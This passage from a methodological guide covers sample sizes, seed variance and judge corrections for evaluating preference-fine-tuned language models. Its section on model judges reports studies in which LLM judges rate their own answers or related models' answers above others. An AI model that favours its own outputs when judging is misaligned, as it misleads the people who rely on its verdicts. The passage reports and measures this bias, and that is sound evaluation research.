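Miller's main worked example has no sampling noise and requires 80% power to detect a difference of 3 points. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, this takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, the value of 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. The example assumes that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives $\omega^2 = 1/12$ and 727 questions. The figure of 969 corresponds to a correlation of one third. A thousand questions is still a sensible round number, but the gap between 727 and 969 shows how much the requirement depends on a correlation that evaluators usually have to guess.

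Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to remove noise. A lower temperature makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, but it also changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model goes from slightly favouring an answer to always giving it, and the minimum variance triples.

### Judgments that share a prompt

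Repeated judgments on one prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than judgments on separate prompts. If each prompt receives $K$ judgments and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ judgments are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 1,000 judgments on 200 prompts, five for each, with a correlation of 0.3. The denominator is $1 + 4\times 0.3 = 2.2$, so the 1,000 judgments are worth about 455. An analyst who ignores this reports a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points when the correct one is ±4.6, and the smallest win rate that the study can reliably detect is 57.6% instead of 55.1%.

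Collecting more judgments on the same prompts soon adds little. With this correlation, 200 prompts can never provide more information than $200/0.3 \approx 667$ independent judgments, which is too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its limit at the same correlation is about 267. This limit casts doubt on Lee's estimate that a typical close pair on MT-Bench needs about 1,900 judgments, because 80 questions could provide that much information about how the models would do on other questions only if judgments of the same question were almost uncorrelated.

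When the evaluator doesn't know the correlation, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate its effect from the data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations from the average within each cluster $c$. If they all have the same sign, they don't cancel, and the standard error rises. Clusters can also consist of related prompts. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, and its clustered standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. Its 2,500 questions therefore gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones.

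Lee found almost no effect of clustering in the Arena data, but only because nearly every vote had its own prompt. When suitable prompts are plentiful, evaluators should likewise collect one judgment on each of many prompts. Repeated judgments make more sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them.

### Can 50 prompts be enough?

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded that a much lower number, 50 articles, is enough in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, a paper from an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop. They hired proofreaders to rank summaries by three models, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4, using 100 articles from each of three news collections. They then drew 1,000 samples of 25 or 50 from those articles and checked whether the preferred model changed.

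Their result is mostly what the formula would predict. In six of the nine comparisons the preferred model won at least 79% of the time, and detecting a 79% win rate takes about 31 judgments. The conclusion doesn't extend to closely matched models. StableLM beat FlanT5 by only 54% to 46%, and a preference that weak would reverse in about a quarter of fresh samples of 50 articles. Shaib and colleagues nevertheless report no reversals in samples of 50, which is hard to reconcile with the 54% figure. Their method also can't detect errors in the full set of 100 judged articles, because they drew every smaller sample from it.

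The more useful finding is that the win rates depended on the instructions. When the proofreaders imagined that they were monitoring the news for important world events, StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 fell from 54% to 47%. When they considered only which summary best captured the main details, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21% to well over half. Adding more articles would not resolve these differences, because the proofreaders were answering different questions. On text quality, two of the three pairs of proofreaders also agreed only about as often as they would by chance.

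### Stopping early

An evaluator who doesn't know the margin in advance can collect judgments in stages and stop once the answer is clear, but doing this informally is risky. Someone who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference between equal models about 14% of the time.

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) recommends interim testing, a method from medical trials. The researcher decides beforehand how many times to check the results and uses a stricter significance threshold at each check. The paper analyzes 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 human ratings per system. For most of the common language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons found a significant difference. Interim testing would have saved up to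 18% of the ratings at the same power. That is worthwhile, but the evaluators would have needed at least twice as many ratings for half of their comparisons to reach significance reliably.

### Model judges and random error

Most evaluators now avoid these costs by asking a language model to choose the better response. The main trade-off already appeared in machine translation research. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes human judgments as unbiased but noisy, and automatic scores as biased but consistent. It found that an automatic score could identify the better translation system more reliably than a small number of people, especially when the systems were close. For summaries, however, ROUGE disagreed with the human verdict on about 30% of pairs of systems, and almost all of that error was bias, so a larger test set would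 barely have reduced it.

Random errors are the easier problem. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of prompts and is equally likely to err in either direction. If people prefer the trained model on 60% of prompts, the judge chooses it on 80% of those and on 20% of the rest:

$$0.8\times 0.6 + 0.2\times 0.4 = 0.56.$$

If a judge is correct 80% of the time, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%. The margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes 730 judgments instead of 263, or 2.8 times as many. In general, a judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the margin by $2a-1$ and the number of judgments needed by $1/(2a-1)^2$.

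Real judges can be less accurate than this. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of comparisons. If its errors were equal in both directions, a 60% win rate would be measured as about 54%, and detecting it would take 7.4 times as many judgments. Some of this disagreement arises because people also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so even an excellent judge could not match individual verdicts much more often. Model verdicts are cheap enough that an evaluator can usually afford several thousand. Errors that are equal in both directions also never make the worse model look better on average.

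### Errors that favour one model

The outcome is quite different when the judge's errors favour one side. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to win rates, $q_1$ is how often it chooses the trained model when people do, and $q_0$ is how often it chooses the opponent when people do. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge's average verdict is

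$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

One of their examples has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. When the models are equally good, this judge agrees with people 80% of the time, as before, but it gives the trained model a win rate of 60%. A trained model that people prefer a third of the time would get 50%. With 10,000 prompts, the confidence interval for two equal models would run from 59% to 61%, which excludes the true value of 50%. An overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge is safe to use, and the evaluator needs to know how often the judge errs in favor of each model.

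A judge could have this kind of bias because it prefers its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answer. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing the names reduced the gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding them offers little protection. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results don't show whether a model's ranking of its own answer or the other judges' ranking is closer to clinical opinion.

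Self-preference is easy to overstate, because a good model may prefer its own answers when they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges scored their own answers significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge's errors can also be mistaken for self-preference, since a weak judge makes mistakes on hard questions whoever wrote the answers. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

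The bias may also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. When a fine-tuned model is compared with its own starting point, a general bias toward their family affects both and should partly cancel. It won't cancel if the judge also supplied the training preferences, because only the fine-tuned model has been trained on them.

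*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that combining judges and swapping the order of responses reduce the differences between judges, but not the biases they share. Its judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator doesn't have to settle where a bias comes from in order to correct it. The simplest method is prediction-powered inference. The judge gives its verdict on a large set of prompts, people judge a random sample from the same source, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

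$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i}_{\text{judge, large set}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)}_{\text{judge minus people, small set}},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the judge's verdict, $Y$ is the human one, and each equals 1 if the trained model wins.

Suppose a judge gives the trained model a 60% win rate on 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, the judge chooses the trained model 61% of the time and people choose it 52% of the time. Subtracting this 9-point gap from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 51%. If the judge and the people disagree on a fifth of those 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 55%. The interval includes 50%, so the trained model may be no improvement.

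This method is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. When the win rate is near 50% and the errors are balanced, a judge with less than 75% accuracy makes the estimate less precise than the human labels would be on their own. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{small}}\big).$$

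Here $\bar Y_{\text{small}}$ is the win rate according to people on the small set, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the win rates according to the judge on each set. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the simpler method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. It is about 0.6 for the judge with 80% accuracy.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. It estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from the human-labelled prompts and solves the earlier equation for the true win rate:

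$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two methods in large samples. Their formulas give the number of human judgments that each method needs to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power. The table lists these numbers for balanced errors and unlimited verdicts from the judge. Without a judge, detecting that win rate with the same power takes 1,050 human judgments.

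| Judge's agreement with people | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6,800 | 1,330 | 910 |
| 80% | 1,870 | 840 | 670 |
| 90% | 590 | 420 | 380 |

Even with the best method, a model judge that agrees with people 80% of the time saves only about a third of the human labels, and one with GPT-5.2's 68% agreement saves about an eighth. With either judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more human labels than a study with no model judge. A study therefore needs at least several hundred human judgments to establish a 55% human win rate, however many model verdicts it collects.

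Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains unbiased when the human-labelled set contains a different share of wins from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Reusing old error rates for a new model is unsafe after preference fine-tuning, because training changes the style of the responses and the judge may make different mistakes on the new style. For each new pair of models, people should judge the responses to a fresh random sample of the test prompts. Since the evaluator controls that sample, the more precise PPI++ is usually the better choice.

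Most work on prediction-powered inference also assumes that the evaluator chooses what to compare without looking at earlier votes. Leaderboards often violate this assumption by directing new votes to the most closely matched models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where the evaluator chooses each pair of models based on earlier results.

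## How many training runs are needed?

Testing a claim about a recipe requires repeated training runs, and more judgments can't replace them. The number of runs needed depends on how much models trained with the same recipe differ. Researchers have measured differences ranging from a few tenths of a percentage point to nearly eight points.

### What a seed changes

The random seed usually sets the order of examples, the starting values of any new weights and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled responses. Small differences between runs can grow during reinforcement learning because the policy is trained on its own responses, and a slightly different policy produces different ones.

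Runs with new seeds often repeat only part of the training. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screen, first by imitating a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. They ran the reinforcement learning with three seeds but started every run from the same imitation-trained checkpoint, so the differences between runs don't include any variation from repeating the imitation stage. Similarly, in RLHF, changing the PPO seed leaves the SFT model, the reward model and the preference data unchanged. It is also worth checking that the seed setting has an effect, because in the OXRL study it had none.

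### How much do runs differ?

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem before anyone applied RLHF to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated robot ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms.

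Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning. They taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and trained one version three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek problems, a standard deviation (SD) of 4.4 points. Decoding always used the most probable next word, so random sampling of answers did not cause the gap. The low-scoring model's output lacked the requested answer line on 41% of problems, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. Some of the gap may therefore reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

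Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules using single runs. All of those single-run differences were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions. Other measurements varied little across the three models. All three reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. The SD for one measurement is therefore a poor guide to the SD for another, even in the same models.

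Seeds can also reverse the direction of an effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Labels showed which decisions were correct, so training needed no reward model. To test whether the decisions depended on the model's written reasoning, they measured how often a decision changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, and how often it changed when they kept only the first half. The "dependence gap" is the first rate minus the second, and it is positive if the content of the reasoning matters.

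Three runs of the same training with different seeds gave dependence gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A significance test across the evaluation examples gave p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and less than one in a million, respectively. A researcher who had trained only the second model would have reported the opposite result from one who had trained only the third, each with strong statistical evidence.

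Mendi and Bent also trained three models with a bonus for depending on the reasoning, with gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The bonus raised the average gap by 0.056, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.055. Among the nine possible pairs of one run with the bonus and one without, the bonus seems to help in six, seems to hurt in two and makes no difference in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run is the experimental unit when researchers compare rewards.

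Other studies found much smaller differences between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, rewarding some for passing just the tests with small inputs and others for passing every test. With three seeds per setting, the SD of the share of problems solved was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and between 0.7 and 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model solved about 62% of problems with either reward, but on hard problems the stricter reward cut the share of programs that ran out of time or memory from 17.3% to 8.7% and raised the share with other errors from 37.5% to 49.0%. These changes are far larger than the differences between seeds, so three runs are enough to establish their direction. The variation between seeds still depended on the measure. When the larger model was trained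 on every test, the SD was 0.2 points for problems solved and 3.3 points for errors on hard problems.

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that extra runs shrank an effect without removing it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on demonstrations of tool use and then applied reinforcement learning. In their main experiment, with one run each, demonstrations selected for longer reasoning before each tool call beat the full set by 3.51 points. Adding two more runs of each reduced the average lead to 2.11 points, because the lead in the extra runs averaged only 1.4. The selected demonstrations scored higher with every seed, but the p-value depends on whether the t-test assumes equal SDs. The SDs were 0.19 points for the selected demonstrations and 1.08 for the full set. The p-value is about 0.03 if the test treats them as equal and about 0.07 if it allows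 them to differ.

The same experiment included a finer comparison that is harder to trust. Hu and colleagues also trained on a random selection that matched the winning one in data source, tool type, number of calls and length. That run scored 1.36 points lower, which they take as a sign that reasoning before each call has a benefit of its own. They may be right, but the gap is between single runs and is only slightly larger than the SD of the full-set runs.

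Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to the program that checks a model's code, to see how many errors the training could tolerate. With an accurate checker, the final scores of four Qwen3 8B runs had an SD of 1.3 points, and those of three GLM4 9B runs had an SD of 0.6. Their test contained only 90 problems, so each problem was worth 1.1 points. If every run had a 50% chance of solving each of nine problems, and the same results on the other 81, the scores would have an SD of about 1.7 points even if all the runs were equally good. A larger test would reduce this part of the spread.

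| Study | Kind of training | Runs per setting | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, 35B | 3 | SD 4.4 points |
| Mendi and Bent | RL on labelled decisions, 8B | 3 | SD 0.09 and 0.02 in the dependence gap |
| Plesner and colleagues | RL with verifiable rewards (code), 8B and 9B | 4 and 3 | SD 1.3 and 0.6 points |
| Hu and colleagues | SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards (tool use), 7B | 3 | SD 1.1 and 0.2 points |
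| Zheng and colleagues | RL with verifiable rewards (code), 7B and 32B | 3 | SD 0.7–1.0 and up to about 0.5 points |
| Li Chen and colleagues | RL with verifiable rewards (screen clicks), 2B | 3 | Highest minus lowest: 0.4 to 0.9 points |

None of these studies trained a policy on human preferences, so their SDs are only a rough guide for RLHF or DPO. Win rates are also on a different scale from accuracy. Researchers who make claims about a preference fine-tuning recipe should measure the spread of their own win rates.

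### The number of runs per arm

Suppose a study compares two recipes, which statisticians call the arms of the study, and trains $R$ models with each. If the runs of each recipe have an SD of $\sigma$, the average of $R$ runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/R$, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/R$. As with win rates, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ in 90% of studies requires it to be $1.96+1.28=3.24$ standard errors from zero:

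$$\Delta = 3.24\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{R}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R = 2\,(3.24)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 21\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their own results. With an SD of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

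The table gives the number of runs for other cases. An effect of 2 means the recipes differ by twice the SD between runs.

| True effect, in run SDs | Runs per arm, 90% power | Runs per arm, 80% power | Runs of the trained arm against one fixed model, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 251 | 168 |

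The last column applies when researchers ask whether a recipe improves one particular starting model. That model is fixed, so only the trained arm varies between runs, and the variance is $\sigma^2/R$ instead of $2\sigma^2/R$. The trained arm then needs half as many runs, and the other arm needs none. This smaller number of runs is not enough to show that the recipe improves SFT models in general, because that claim covers starting models the researchers have not tried.

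These numbers apply when the researchers already know the SD. If they estimate it from the same runs, they need about one more run per arm when comparing two recipes, or about two more runs when comparing one recipe with a fixed model. The correction matters most for small studies, where it raises three runs per arm to four.

The formula can also be used to work out what differences a small study could have detected. Huang and colleagues' summarisation reproduction used four seeds per size, enough to reliably detect differences between sizes of at least about 2.3 SDs. Plesner and colleagues report that average scores stayed within one point of the baseline when the checker was wrong up to 20% of the time. With an SD of 1.3 points, they would have needed about 36 runs per arm to reliably detect a one-point loss, and they had between three and six. Their 95% interval for the effect of 20% errors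 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They acknowledge that losses could be larger than one point and that their results don't establish a general tolerance.

Pairing the runs, so that both methods in a pair start from the same SFT checkpoint and each pair uses a different one, can reduce the number of runs needed. A correlation of $\rho$ between the scores in a pair multiplies the required number by $1-\rho$. Using the same seed for both methods may help little by itself, because methods that update the policy differently soon sample different responses.

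### What three runs can miss

Most of the studies above used three runs per setting, which is too few to measure an SD well. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. For the Greek models, whose estimated SD was 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting an effect of 6.3 points would need only three runs per arm if the true SD were at the lower end of that interval, but about 400 if it were at the upper end. Planning for 11 runs is reasonable, but that figure depends on an imprecise estimate of the SD.

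A small spread across three runs is also weak evidence that the true spread is small. Hu and colleagues' estimated SD of 0.19 points is compatible with a true SD of 1.2, slightly more than they measured in the other arm.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of missing a failure that affects one run in three | Highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures (95% confidence) |
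|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 30% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 13% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | Under 0.1% | 14% |

If researchers expect runs to vary about equally across several settings, they can combine those settings to narrow the interval for the SD. Zheng and colleagues ran each of three settings three times at each model size. Pooling the nine runs for one size gives an interval from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate, which is much narrower than three runs can give and requires no extra training.

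An SD can also be the wrong summary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that two of their models scored about 76 and one scored far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than like even scatter. If a recipe fails one time in three, three runs will include no failures about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$, and the recipe will then appear better and more consistent than it is. Comparing two recipes for reliability takes many more runs than comparing their averages. Researchers would need about 60 runs of each recipe to distinguish a failure rate of one in three from one in ten with 90% power.

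The range of three runs is also too narrow to use as a margin of error. It averages only 1.7 SDs, while two single runs of the *same* recipe differ by more than 2.8 SDs about 5% of the time. A gap between two single runs should therefore be well above the three-run range before anyone relies on it. Li Chen and colleagues found that three runs of their best configuration differed by at most 0.9 points on images like those in training and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two tests with real screenshots. They conclude that their results are effectively reproducible, because these ranges are smaller than the gaps between that configuration and those that omit reinforcement learning or start it later. But this isn't true on the images like those in training, where the model scored 76.5% both before and after reinforcement learning. The lead of at least 2.9 points over configurations with a later start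 on OSWorld-G, one of the screenshot tests, is much more convincing.

### Reporting the best run

Researchers who train several models are often tempted to report only the best one. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 SDs above the recipe's true mean. That is about 1.2 points if the SD is one point, and about 5 points if the SD is as large as in the Greek study. When a new method gets five runs and an equally good baseline gets one, the new method has the highest score five times out of six.

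*Preference learning made easy* advises practitioners to train with several seeds. This is sensible for a developer who wants one good model, because the developer can release the best one. But the released checkpoint may well be better than a typical run, so it is a mistake to use its score as evidence about the recipe.

The chosen checkpoint's score is also too high if the developer uses the same test to choose it and to report its score. Suppose the runs' true scores have an SD of one point, and the test adds independent error with an SD of one point to each score. The highest-scoring of five runs then appears to be 1.6 points above average, but only half of that lead is real. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased score.

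Comparing the best of five runs from each method still favours the more variable method. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the full set of demonstrations had the lower average and the larger SD. With five runs per set, the expected gap between the best runs would be about 1.1 points, half the gap between the averages. Researchers who want to know which method is better should compare the averages and publish every score, including those of failed runs.

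Reporting only the best checkpoint from each run can similarly hide variation. Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B twice. The best checkpoints averaged 65.8 points with an SD of 0.1, while the final checkpoints averaged 50.5 with an SD of 2.5. In all eight settings they repeated, the best checkpoints varied less than the final ones.

### Dividing a budget between runs and prompts

A study of two recipes has two main sources of random error: the runs and the prompts. Suppose the researchers train $R$ models with each recipe, pair each model with one from the other recipe, and divide $P$ prompts equally among the pairs, with one judgment per prompt. The variance of the measured difference is then

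$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}.$$

The first term comes from the runs-per-arm formula. In the second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the SD of a single verdict, which is about 50 points when the models are closely matched. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for a run SD of one point.

| Runs per arm | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
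|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With one run per arm, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.5, and no number of prompts can bring it below 1.4. Adding runs helps little when there are few prompts. With 1,000 prompts, going from one run per arm to five reduces the standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.7. Five runs per arm with 10,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.8 points.

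The best division of a budget depends on the relative costs. If a training run costs $c_{\text{run}}$ and a judgment costs $c_{\text{prompt}}$, the variance for a given total cost is lowest when

$$\frac{P}{R} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{prompt}}}}.$$

Plesner and colleagues' runs took about 64 GPU-hours each, or roughly \$200 at \$3 per GPU-hour. If a human judgment costs \$0.50, the best ratio is $50 \times \sqrt{400} = 1{,}000$ judgments for each pair of runs. A \$5,000 budget would then cover five runs per arm and 6,000 judgments, for a standard error of 0.9 points. The same budget spent on one run per arm and 9,200 judgments would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

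Published intervals often cover only one of the two terms. The usual interval for a win rate accounts for variation between prompts but not between runs. Plesner and colleagues' intervals cover only the runs, because they describe how the average score would vary with new seeds on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not resample the problems or use an untouched test set. Suppose the effect of a faulty checker varies from problem to problem with an SD of 20 points. A test of 90 problems would then add a standard error of $20/\sqrt{90} \approx 2.1$ points, and the interval for 20% errors would be about twice as wide.

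Researchers who have several runs per arm can estimate both terms by resampling. They repeatedly draw a new set of runs and a new set of prompts from their data, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time. With only three runs per arm, the draws reflect only the variation among those three, so the resulting interval will tend to be too narrow.

### Can one run be enough?

A researcher who has trained only one model might argue that its score hardly changed over the last several checkpoints, so another run would probably score about the same. This argument confuses two kinds of variation. Every checkpoint in a run shares the same starting weights, the same early data and the same lucky or unlucky responses from early in training. If the score fluctuates within a run with an SD of $\sigma_{\text{within}}$, and the fluctuations at $K$ checkpoints are independent, the average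 over those checkpoints has a variance of

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{K}.$$

Averaging over more checkpoints reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. A perfectly smooth curve would show that $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is small, but $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ could still be large. The argument would work if training lasted long enough for the model to lose all trace of its early history, but that is a strong assumption about a short fine-tuning run.

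Repeating the evaluation of one model doesn't help either. Li Chen and colleagues tested one checkpoint three times on different GPUs, and it answered 278 of 510 questions correctly each time. They correctly concluded that their evaluation added no random error, and they trained more models to learn about other sources of random error.

Their comparison of early and late starts also shows how one pair of runs can look like many. Reinforcement learning that began early in the imitation stage gave better results on real screenshots than reinforcement learning that began late, at every checkpoint they compared. Those checkpoints are not separate confirmations, because they come from the same runs. They also compared early and late starts under three different imitation methods, which is better evidence because each method had its own pair of runs. Starting early scored 1.2, 2.0 and 1.9 points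 higher. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, although each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

One run is enough to show that something is possible, as it is for claims about a finished checkpoint. Mendi and Bent, for instance, trained one model with a penalty for wrongly staying silent. It missed only 15.8% of the moments when it should have spoken and still wrote out its reasoning every time. They presented this as proof that such a model can exist, without claiming that the penalty would usually have this effect.

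A single run of each recipe can also support a comparison if the effect is very large and earlier work has established the SD. With one run per arm, 90% power requires an effect of about 4.6 SDs by the formula. That is 2.3 points if the SD is 0.5, as in the larger programming model, but 20 points if it is 4.4, as in the Greek study. Good evidence for the SD has to come from repeated runs of the same kind of training, evaluated with the same measurement.

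### When runs are too expensive to repeat

The compute required is the most common objection to repeated runs and a serious one for the largest models, but fine-tuning often takes less compute than the objection suggests. Zheng and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU-hours (256 GPUs for about 44 hours) to train their 32-billion-parameter model once, and still ran three settings with three seeds each. A run of their 7-billion-parameter model took about 600 GPU-hours. Researchers with enough compute to try six variations of a method can usually run three of them twice instead.

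Developers of frontier models could estimate the SD on smaller models and apply it to a single large run. The programming results offer some support for this, because the smaller model varied more than the larger one, so the estimate would be conservative. But the two models came from different families and had different SFT, and three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of either SD. A developer should also repeat the large run at least once where possible. Two runs are too few to measure an SD, but a gap of several points between them would show that the small-model estimate was too low.

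Researchers can also save compute by analysing runs they need anyway. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained 15 models with different data and schedules, and found that a second phase of training was associated with accuracy 6.9 points lower (p = 0.0008). This was their only accuracy effect that held up after they found a 7.7-point gap between seeds. Although the effect was smaller than that gap, it held up because each side of the comparison included many separately trained models. The same design would suit preference fine-tuning, where a developer may train dozens of policies while adjusting the KL penalty and the data. The developer must vary the feature of interest independently of the other changes, or the comparison will mix their effects.

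If even this is impossible, the developer can still make a well-supported claim about the checkpoint. Expense is a good reason to do only one run, but a single run doesn't show how another would turn out.

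## Must the reward model and its preference data be replicated too?

A claim about an RLHF recipe covers the reward model and the comparisons behind it, so repeating only the last stage of training understates how much the results could vary. Suppose a team fits one reward model and trains ten policies against it with different PPO seeds. If the reward model happens to favour answers in list form, all ten policies may learn to write lists, and the team will see ten reassuringly similar results. Under the full recipe, the variance of a policy's score has three parts:

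$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reward}} + \sigma^2_{\text{policy}}.$$

Scores vary with the set of comparisons drawn, the reward model fitted to those comparisons, and the policy run against that reward model. Ten runs under one reward model measure only the variation between policy runs. If each source has an SD of one point, the standard error calculated from those runs will be about 0.3 points, but the true standard error of their average is $\sqrt{1+1+0.1} \approx 1.4$ points.

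Huang and colleagues' summarisation reproduction varied the reward model's seed too, but not the comparisons.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

The most thorough evidence on reward-model seeds comes from *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023). They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using seeds that changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of these models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third, summarising news articles accurately, used labels for whether one text follows from another.

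The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out human comparisons, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have treated them as interchangeable. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with an SD of 0.8 points, and no other size or preference task had a larger SD.

The reward models agreed much less when selecting the best of many responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the same Reddit summary.

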